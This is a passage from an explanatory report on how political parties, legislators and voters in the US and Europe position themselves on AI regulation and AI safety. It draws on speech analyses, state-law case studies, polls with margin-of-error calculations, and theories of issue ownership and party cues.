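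Radical-right politicians sounded much like mainstream conservatives, emphasizing national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. This is surprising because several earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats were split. Those who described a threat usually asked for regulation, while those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for support and investment.

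The party families differed much less in how often they mentioned AI and work. Liberal parties mentioned it most, and greens and the radical left least, but the estimates overlapped. Budge and Farlie measure issue ownership by what parties stress, and by that measure no family owned the issue. It looked more like a position issue on which most parties happened to take the same side.

Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enablement, while opposition parties leaned towards calling it a threat and favouring regulation. This difference held after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the one between left and right. The researchers suggest it arises because governments have to answer for economic growth and run public services that are adopting AI. If the same is true of AI safety,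 a party that promises strict rules in opposition will want them less once it is in office, which would help explain why commitments lapse. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers compared governing parties with opposition parties and did not follow each party as it moved in and out of office.

In the study's exploratory analysis of speeches that asked for regulation, the largest group, 36.1%, concerned copyright and the protection of artists and the media. Only 13.0% concerned software that manages workers, gig work or human oversight. The study does not cover catastrophic risk. The second step of its search set aside about 14,000 speeches as not being about work, and any debate on losing control of AI would mostly be among those. Party positions on that subject could be quite different. Josh Hawley, for example, wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause,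 although his party mostly welcomes AI.

### Manifestos and the European Parliament

A manifesto shows what a party chose to put in front of voters, unlike a speech, which responds to the day's debate. CAIS's *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025) summarises a study of the 2024 European elections by Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach. They read the manifestos of European parties and of major national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. AI was not a prominent campaign issue. Among parties that discussed it, those on the left stressed regulation and effects on society, while those on the right stressed economic opportunity. Parties broadly agreed on principles such as ethics, transparency and keeping AI centred on people. Because the study was qualitative, it is better evidence of how parties described AI than of how much space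 they gave it.

German manifestos from the same election show both the agreement and the division. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the Social Democrats wanted AI to follow "European values", without defining them, and also discussed AI in connection with employees' rights. The Christian Democrats placed digital policy under the economy and security. The pledge on European values carried little risk, as promises on valence issues usually do, and a voter would have struggled to tell later whether the party had kept it.

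AI appeared in nearly every manifesto in Britain's general election a month later. Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, found two parties most concerned with regulation, two with the public interest and one with innovation, while a sixth did not mention AI. Counting the manifestos that mention AI would hide these differences. Finding AI safety commitments in the narrow sense would require looking for specific duties on the developers of the most capable models, as in Labour's pledge.

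Descriptions of AI can also be slow to change. Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, when the European Union wrote its AI Act. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the documents described AI in much the same way before and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, as something politicians could govern effectively, but only by coordinating their rules. A shock such as the hacking incidents of 2026 might therefore lead politicians to talk more about AI without changing what they say. However, the launch of a popular product like ChatGPT may be a poor guide to how politicians respond to an attack.

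### What American state legislators thought before ChatGPT

Jacobson and colleagues ran their survey even earlier, emailing 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. In total, 129 offices in 44 states took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample included only about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so a gap between the parties of less than about 17 points could easily be due to chance. Those who answered were probably also more interested in AI than other legislators.

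Some 96% of legislators agreed with the general statement that AI should be "carefully managed", which hardly any politician would deny. Questions that made them choose between two opposing views were more useful. Sixty-five per cent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three per cent, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than not too difficult to address.

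Democrats and Republicans disagreed over what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred government to monitor AI and offer incentives, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Across both parties, just under half wanted formal regulation, so some of the 65% who wanted to "start regulating" must have meant something milder. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up government's own expertise in AI. That could matter for bodies such as the American AI institute, whose purpose is to provide that expertise.

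The gap between the parties depended on how AI was used. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits for social media recommendations (53% and 48%) and self-driving cars (28% and 31%). The shares differed much more for police use (51% and 18%) and autonomous weapons (65% and 29%). The parties already had opposing reputations on policing and defence.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, on 12 questions that 91 legislators had answered in full. The main dimension, which accounted for 53.9% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation. A legislator's party had little to do with their position on this dimension, but it did matter for a second one, which accounted for 21%. So a cautious Republican and a cautious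 Democrat could at that time have had more in common on AI than either had with some members of their own party.

### Four triggers in five state laws

Jacobson and colleagues then examined how legislators decided on real bills by going through the committee hearings, speeches and votes behind five laws.

| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
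| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that use only AI to select people for in-person interviews must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against, in both chambers |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results | Split on party lines |
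| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and state schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

How legislators defined the problem affected how much support the bill won in Idaho. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first wanted proof that the software was free from bias. Another representative denied that such bias existed, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers argued that it was theoretical, whereas the unfairness of cash bail was real. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then removed the test for bias and concentrated on letting people see inside the "black box". The legislature passed this version unanimously, so the final vote does not show the earlier dispute. In Colorado in 2021, supporters of the insurance bill kept racial discrimination at the centre of their case, and every Republican could treat the bill as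 part of an existing argument between the parties.

The Illinois laws show how the choice of policy tool can affect legislators' support. The 2019 law required employers only to give notice and get consent, and one Republican welcomed it as a "personal protection bill". Two years later, some legislators opposed a duty to report applicants' race and ethnicity as an unfair burden on small businesses, even though the state attached no fee, certificate or penalty to it. Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended the duty as "dipping our toe in the water".

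The researchers call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted notice and consent because it headed off stricter rules, and Democrats because they hoped to add stricter rules later. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would give employers cover to use AI without doing anything about discrimination. The same doubt applies to cross-party support for light rules on frontier AI, since a legislator who votes for a transparency law may see it as a first step or as the limit.

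**Who spoke for and against a bill** differed sharply between the two Colorado debates. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, while only an industry association and the company Clearview AI opposed it. The police, who would have used the technology, were divided, and an association of police chiefs encouraged a pause. The survey gives some support to the idea that academics help. On average, both parties ranked academics second among the groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects, although Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

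Businesses sometimes support regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the Idaho bill. Those companies would have lost customers if software had led courts to release more people without bail. Jacobson and colleagues argue that such "disrupted industries" can win over Republicans who would normally resist new rules, and that these industries often know state legislatures better than young technology companies do.

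The fourth trigger is **the policy area a bill belongs to**. Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for the politicians, officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a subject, together with their usual ways of describing and solving its problems. In subsystem shopping, advocates deliberately choose a favourable subsystem. They may stay in the same legislature but change what the bill appears to be about. In the better-known practice of venue shopping, they choose an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

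The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as another argument about crime. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some who had opposed the bill became interested, because the question was now how government itself used AI. Chaney made a similar appeal when he held up his phone and asked what else people would learn to accept.

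Five laws are too few to establish how much each trigger matters. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses, regulated bodies and the role of race in the debate. The two Illinois laws addressed different problems with different tools. Any one of these differences could have produced the difference in voting. The cases are evidence that a bill's design can bring out or avoid party conflict, but weaker evidence about which part of the design to change.

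The findings give reasons both to expect and to doubt cooperation on frontier AI. Loss of control over AI is a new problem without a long partisan history, and academics are prominent among those who warn about it. Both features made cooperation easier in these states. But many advocates want a regulator that could stop a company from releasing a model, which is far stricter than the reporting duty that lost the Illinois bill some of its Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues also expected AI developers to lobby in a more organised way, which would leave fewer debates like the one in which Clearview AI stood almost alone.

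### Local officials after ChatGPT

For a time the parties seemed to be moving closer together on regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and again a year later (504 respondents). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed from 32 points to 16.

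ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, although Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect by 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. By 2023, those figures were 22% and 55%.

As in the state survey, the parties had similar expectations of AI's effects but different views on policy. Across both years, 72% of officials thought regulation ensuring that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" would help the country, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree. That wording combines safety with fairness, an issue that had split the parties in Colorado. These opinions may not have been firm, since 52% of officials said they would not feel informed enough to make a decision about AI, and 57% did not expect to make one in the next few years.

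### Congress in 2026

By 2026, what members of Congress said about AI mostly matched their party's position. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, collected members' public statements and bills on AI and found enough to classify 256 of the 535 senators and representatives. Among those classified, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical and fewer than 15% were positive. The rest had mixed views.

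Mathur counted members as critical if, for example, they had sponsored a bill to add safeguards or had spoken sceptically about the technology. Members counted as positive if they had argued for deregulation to help AI advance. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements, and some labels changed as a result. Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and the count covers less than half of Congress. Members who have said nothing about AI may hold weaker or less partisan views than those who have spoken about it.

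The labels also combine subjects that the narrow sense of AI safety keeps separate. Senator Mike Lee, for example, showed a positive attitude by calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure, but that does not show whether he would want the government to test dangerous models. Members of both parties have also voted together on some questions. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws.

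Democrats were less comfortable with their label than Republicans. The first version of the list had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their offices objected that "critical" was too simple. Those dozen make up 9% of the 134 Democrats on the list. One of them, Representative Dave Min, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not prepare for AI. He was moved to the mixed group after sending NOTUS a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

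Some Democrats did not want to be known as critics of AI even for one article, which would make it harder for voters to associate the issue with their party. They may have been protecting donations from the industry, as an expert at the Brookings Institution suggested, or they may have wanted both the benefits of AI and the safeguards.

The contrast with the local officials suggests that the parties moved apart after 2023, but does not prove it. Local officials answered a question about regulation anonymously, whereas members of Congress spoke publicly, in a more partisan institution, about AI in general. Members describe a change. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that cooperation "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed President Trump's initial hands-off approach. If he is right, the order of events fits Carmines and Stimson's account, in which a national leader takes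 a position and other politicians follow.

### Bills and opinions that leave no record

A legislature can only vote on what its leaders bring forward. In 2024 the House's leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who together backed 85 recommendations on AI. When such ideas never reach the floor, voting records cannot show who would have supported them or which party stopped them. Similarly, if a governing party never introduces a bill it promised, its members never have to vote on it, so voting records rarely show that the promise lapsed.

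Jacobson and colleagues face a related problem because they studied only enacted laws. State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. The researchers found that 19 passed, six of which imposed new rules. They studied five of these and left out an Alabama law because they found too few records. They chose enacted laws because these have fuller hearings and several rounds of votes, and they argue that the same triggers would operate in bills that failed. That is plausible, but if party conflict defeated many of the other bills, the study will understate how often a trigger causes a bill to fail. Comparing similar bills that passed and failed would be a fairer test.

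Chueri and Törnberg used only debates of the full lower house, so their collection leaves out upper chambers and committee hearings, where legislators question experts and work through the details of a bill. In Britain, it was members of the House of Lords who proposed last-resort powers to shut down AI systems, and the collection would not have included their speeches.

Politicians' private views are even harder to observe. A member may vote with the party while doubting its policy, or support a popular bill after trying in private to weaken it and failing. Anonymous surveys give a better idea of what politicians think, but the survey of state legislators reached only 2% of them. Both that survey and the one of local officials ended by the end of 2023, before most politicians had heard of AI agents.

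## What opinion surveys show about parties and AI

Whether a party owns AI safety depends on what voters think, and several American pollsters asked in 2026 which party people trusted on AI. Most found the two parties about equally trusted. When "neither" was an option, more people chose it than chose either party. Opinion on AI itself, however, has divided along party lines, and Democrats, who used to be less worried about it than Republicans, are now more worried.

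### Which party people trust on AI

Six national polls give a fair picture of the year. In early March, NBC News asked which party was better at handling AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fox News asked a similar question in April, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026). Three more polls followed in September. The New York Times and Siena College asked which party voters trusted more, as Infobae reported in *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC included "both" and "neither" as answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Rasmussen Reports published *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. The last poll, in October, was *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) by Navigator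 Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages.

These reports mostly paraphrase the questions, so the table gives the sense of each one rather than its exact words.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question, as reported | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Which party is better at handling AI | 19% | 20% | Neither 33%, about the same 24% |
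| Fox News, 17–20 April | 1,001 registered voters | Which party would better handle AI | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, 8–13 September | Voters | Which party they trust more on AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Rasmussen, 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters | Which party has the advantage on AI | Ahead | Behind | No party figures in the free summary |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Which party they trust to handle AI | 23% | 21% | Neither 39%, both nearly 20% |
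| Navigator, 1–5 October | Adults | Whether they trust Democrats, or Trump and Republicans, on AI | 32% | 23% | Neither or unsure 44% |

The share of people who picked a party ranged from 39% in NBC's poll to 97% in Fox's. Fox's respondents evidently had little opportunity to say that they trusted neither party. Taken alone, Fox's poll suggests that nearly every voter had a view on which party was better, while NBC's suggests that most did not.

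Offering "neither" as an answer seems to affect how many people choose a party more than which party they choose. Among respondents who chose a party, 49% chose Democrats in the NBC poll, 53% in Fox's, 49% in the Times/Siena poll and 52% in AP-NORC's. The exception is Navigator's poll, at 58%. Navigator asked respondents to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", and 52% of them disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so some may have been judging the president.

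People are unusually reluctant to choose a party on AI. In Navigator's poll, 44% of respondents trusted neither side on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports which party people trust more to address eight other issues. Respondents could also answer "both equally" or "I don't trust either one", and between 10% and 16% chose the latter, depending on the issue.

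In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten in each party said neither was. The objection that issue ownership merely restates party loyalty is therefore weaker here than usual, because many loyal voters did not yet favor their own party on AI.

### How big a lead has to be

The margin of error that a pollster publishes applies to one percentage at a time. A lead is the difference between two percentages from the same sample, and its margin is usually larger. For 95% confidence the formula is:

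margin of the lead = 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two parties' shares and n is the number of respondents. The AP-NORC poll had 2,140 respondents, and the shares were 0.23 for the Democrats and 0.21 for the Republicans. The margin of error for the difference is therefore 1.96 × √[(0.23 + 0.21 − 0.02²) / 2,140] ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The Democrats' two-point lead is consistent with anything from a Republican lead of about one point to a Democratic lead of about five, so the poll does not establish that either party is ahead.

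The true margin is wider still because pollsters weight their samples. If too few young people answer, for example, pollsters give each young respondent more weight, which increases the effect of chance on the result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68, meaning the variance was 68% larger than in a simple random sample. A similar effect in the AP-NORC poll would raise the margin from 2.8 points to about 3.6.

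NBC's one-point Republican lead and Fox's five-point Democratic lead were both within the margin of error, which by the unweighted formula was about 3.9 points for NBC and 6.1 points for Fox. The Times/Siena lead of two points was also within the margin of error, according to World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. Only Navigator's nine-point lead looks too large to be due to chance, since the margin would have been about 4.6 points even with just 1,000 respondents.

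### Whether a lead on AI is about AI

A party can lead on AI simply because it leads on almost everything, as Democrats did for much of 2026. Puck's survey, conducted on the same four days in April as Fox's poll, found Democrats ahead 50% to 44% in voting intentions for Congress. Their five-point lead on AI in Fox's poll was therefore about what general party preference would produce. In November, a week after the midterm elections, Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026) found Democrats ahead on 12 of 13 issues.

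The Times/Siena poll went against this pattern. Democrats led by seven points on the economy, eight on the cost of living, seven on immigration and ten on the deficit. AI was the Republicans' best issue and the only one on which Democrats trailed, though the Republican lead was not reliable. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 points among those under 30.

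Annenberg's February and March survey also helps separate views on AI from the general mood. It asked whether Kamala Harris, had she been president, would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump on eight subjects. One was "Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)", which is closer to an AI safety commitment than the vaguer "handling AI". On AI regulation, 42% said better, 33% said worse and 24% said about the same. Harris's nine-point advantage was within the range for the other seven subjects, which ran from seven points on immigration, drug costs and Venezuela to 18 on healthcare. But the share who expected no difference was higher for AI than for any other subject, where it was between 7% and 19%.

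Independents are the better test of a party's real reputation, and they gave Democrats little special credit on AI. Among independents, Harris led by 16 points on regulating AI, her smallest lead on any of the eight subjects, compared with 31 points on the economy and 45 on healthcare. The survey included only 115 independents, so the margin of error for the 16-point lead is about 15 points before weighting and nearly 20 after it. In Fox's poll, independents preferred the Democrats on AI by 54% to 46%.

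Many adults who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI do not trust Democrats more on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times the share who trusted Democrats more on it. People were also less sure how to judge him on AI than on other subjects. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 30% approved of his handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure, whereas only 3% were unsure about his handling of the economy, immigration or foreign policy. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs", according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

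The parties had little immediate reason to compete for voters on AI. When Puck asked likely voters to name the single biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI in April and 2% in July. In the Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% said that AI or data centres would matter most to their vote, although the figures were much higher in exit polls that let voters rate several issues. If 2% of voters choose a party based on AI, a nine-point lead among them adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to that party's overall margin.

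No party therefore had the clear and lasting lead that ownership requires. None of these polls included a question on which party would better prevent a loss of control over AI, and Infobae noted that the Times/Siena poll had no questions about AI safety. The polls also covered only competence, not which party people think of first.

All this evidence is American. No comparable series appears to have been published for Britain or the rest of Europe, so it is unclear whether Labour's promise of binding rules ever earned it a reputation on AI. A British survey question would have to name at least Labour, the Conservatives, Reform UK, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens, and offer "none of them" as an answer.

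### How concern about AI changed sides

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards the party, who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
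|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT came into wide use. After that, concern rose in one party and fell in the other. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026.

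The seven-point gap in 2026 is probably too large to be chance. The Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026 that included this question had 3,488 respondents. If about 1,600 of them sided with each party, the margin of error for the difference between the parties would be roughly four points. The one-point gap in 2025 was well within that margin.

Most of the change was at the ideological ends of the parties. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans. This pattern fits Carmines and Stimson's theory, since the people who follow politics most closely should be the first to notice where their party stands. But liberals and conservatives may also differ in what they worry about, and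 Pew's question does not distinguish between concerns about jobs, privacy and uncontrollable machines.

Republicans became less worried about AI but hardly more enthusiastic. The share more excited than concerned was 9% in 2023 and 10% in 2026, while the share equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%. Among Democrats, the share more excited than concerned fell from 12% to 9%. Politicians who promote AI without reservation therefore speak for few voters in either party.

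The partisan gap in expectations about jobs also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so. Almost all the change was among Democrats, so the two parties' trends may have different causes.

Opinion can also change quickly and then change back. Among Republicans, AI's net favourability in Navigator's polls (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The September poll coincided with prominent warnings about AI's dangers, and the October poll came a few days after Trump's White House meeting with company leaders. Republicans may have followed the president's lead, or the alarm may have worn off. Either way, a politician who saw only the September figure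 would have overestimated how long the worry would last.

### Agreement on control, disagreement on pace

Democrats and Republicans largely agree that people should stay in charge of AI, as voters usually do on a valence issue. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI remains under human control. The parties differed more over speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% of adults overall. Republicans were more likely to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give it to limiting environmental harm.

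Two other surveys let readers compare the size of the party divide across subjects. One is an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The other is the second wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, from June and July.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
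| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The widest gap is over inequality, on which the parties have argued for generations. The gap over extinction is about half as large, although extinction is the more extreme claim. Majorities of every partisan group, and 73% of all adults, also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. This pattern fits the argument of Jacobson and colleagues that AI divides people most when it is tied to an existing party dispute. It also suggests that a commitment on AI safety in the narrow sense, such as testing models for their ability to hack, could find support among voters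 in both parties.

Views on the risk of extinction from AI still differ somewhat by party, and only a third of adults called the risk high. Campaigners who focus on extinction might do better with Democrats than with Republicans, while those who focus on hacking would start with majority support in both parties.

Support for caution also depends heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred careful development to manage risks and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let China take the lead. Only 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% said strict regulation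 was and 23% were unsure.

Both polls mentioned China, but the first asked about care, which measures support for the goal, and the second asked about strict government rules, which comes closer to measuring support for the means. Supporters of binding rules tend to quote the first kind of result and opponents can quote the second, without either side misreporting what people said. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. That difference is probably within the margin of error for samples of that size, and it shows no sign of the partisan gap found on other questions.

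Polls paid for by advocates need careful reading because the sponsor can choose the questions and what respondents hear first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) is a survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40, carried out with StoppingSocialism.com, a project of the free-market Heartland Institute. One of its questions first tells respondents that some people suggest AI should "take a more influential role in society" and that many Americans are unhappy. A long introduction like that can suggest ideas to respondents before they answer. Such a poll may still be accurate, but its results are most useful when an independent pollster gets similar answers to a neutral question.

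### Trust in AI companies

Views of AI companies have also become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

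Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of one point, and it ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in the year the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop the government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If voters followed their leaders, Republicans should have rated it lower. Some may have respected the refusal, but many may never have heard of it. Navigator found that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and in Puck's July survey 12% of AI users had used Anthropic's model Claude in the past week, compared with 49% for ChatGPT.

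Trust in companies affects which kinds of AI safety commitments voters will accept. To accept a voluntary accord, voters have to believe that companies will keep their promises. If Democrats increasingly doubt this, a Democratic politician gains little by defending such an accord, while a Republican faces less pressure to replace it with a law. However, the Axios Harris figures measure general reputation, and a person can admire a company's products while wanting the government to inspect them.

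### Whether demand for rules works like a thermostat

Public opinion might limit how far AI policy can move in either direction. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995, in work on American public spending, that the public behaves like a thermostat. When policy falls short of what people want, they ask for more of it, and when it goes too far they ask for less. In symbols:

relative preference = preferred policy − actual policy

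Pollsters measure relative preference by asking whether government is doing too little, too much or about the right amount. Relative preference can change even when nobody's underlying view does. Suppose AI regulation is scored from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest possible), and the average Democrat prefers 70 and the average Republican 50.

| Actual policy | Democrats' relative preference | Republicans' relative preference |
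|---|---|---|
| 30, at the start | +40 | +20 |
| 10, after a government withdraws some rules | +60 | +40 |
| 60, after a strict new law | +10 | −10 |

When policy falls from 30 to 10, both parties' demand for more regulation rises by 20 points. After the strict law, Democrats want only slightly more regulation and Republicans want less. The two groups still disagree by the same amount, but their demands move in the same direction. The model also assumes that people notice when policy changes, which is a strong assumption for a subject that 2% of voters put first.

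Under the model, demand for regulation should have risen in both parties after Trump loosened policy in January 2025 by revoking President Biden's order on AI. If concern about AI follows that demand, Pew's figures fit the model only for Democrats, whose concern rose by ten points between 2024 and 2026. Concern among Republicans fell by six points over the same period.

Pew's question is an imperfect test because it measures how people feel about AI in daily life, not whether they want more rules. Preferred policy may also have changed along with actual policy. If the average Republican's preferred level in the example had fallen from 50 to 25 while policy fell from 30 to 10, Republicans' relative preference would have slipped from +20 to +15 even though policy had loosened. Such a large drop in their preferred level would need an explanation, and party cues are an obvious candidate.

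Partisans may also see the same policy differently. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of voters in January 2026 lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident. People who trust the president may assume that sensible controls exist even if few do. Their demand for regulation would then respond to the policy they believe is in place.

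Annenberg's survey comes closer to measuring relative preference. Annenberg asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and interviewed 1,241 people in both waves. Between February–March and June–July, the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The overall increase was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so there may have been no change. Rasmussen's measure of support for regulation also rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64% in September.

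Policy hardly changed between Annenberg's two waves. Trump signed his order on advanced AI security on 2 June, but it created only a voluntary scheme. Under the model, such a small tightening should have slightly reduced demand for more regulation, but by too little for a survey of this size to detect. The same survey did detect a larger shift over those months, a rise of almost 12 points in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas. Opposition rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, as one would expect when both are reacting to the same development.

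A fair test would require asking Annenberg's question before and after the passage of a widely known law, and separating the results by party. If public opinion works like a thermostat, the answer "too little" should become less common among both Democrats and Republicans. Supporters of the party that passed the law would then be less eager for the next one, even if the first was weak. Supporters of strict regulation might fear that a modest law would reduce public demand for a stronger one, while opponents could reply that the public had by then got most of what it wanted. After a repeal, demand should build up again and give a rival party a reason to revive the commitment, unless voters who follow the governing party change their minds along with it.

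## Experiments on whether voters follow party leaders

Pew's annual figures show that Republicans grew less worried about AI after 2023 and Democrats more worried. This could have happened in at least two ways. Republicans may have adopted the president's view, or people who were already relaxed about AI may have moved towards his party, whether because of AI or for other reasons. Annual polls on party and opinion would produce the same percentages either way.

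### Which came first, the party or the opinion

In his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to study whether voters choose a party for its policies or adopt the policies of the party they already support. For example, a Republican who wants strict AI rules might learn that her party opposes them. If she keeps her opinion and votes for someone else, she has put policy first, but if she keeps her party and drops the opinion, she has followed the party.

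Lenz found that voters tended to choose a candidate for reasons other than policy, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's policies. Their earlier policy views rarely changed their vote during a campaign, or even their approval of a candidate. He found this tendency in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections.

A simpler example is a survey from the 2012 presidential campaign, which Lenz described in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. Only about 60% of respondents knew that Barack Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice than Mitt Romney and the Republicans. Among those who did, views on abortion almost perfectly predicted views on unrelated subjects. For example, 74% of people who thought abortion should always be legal approved of Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal.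 The pattern was absent among people who did not know where the parties stood. Lenz concluded that voters were adjusting at least one of the two opinions to fit their candidate.

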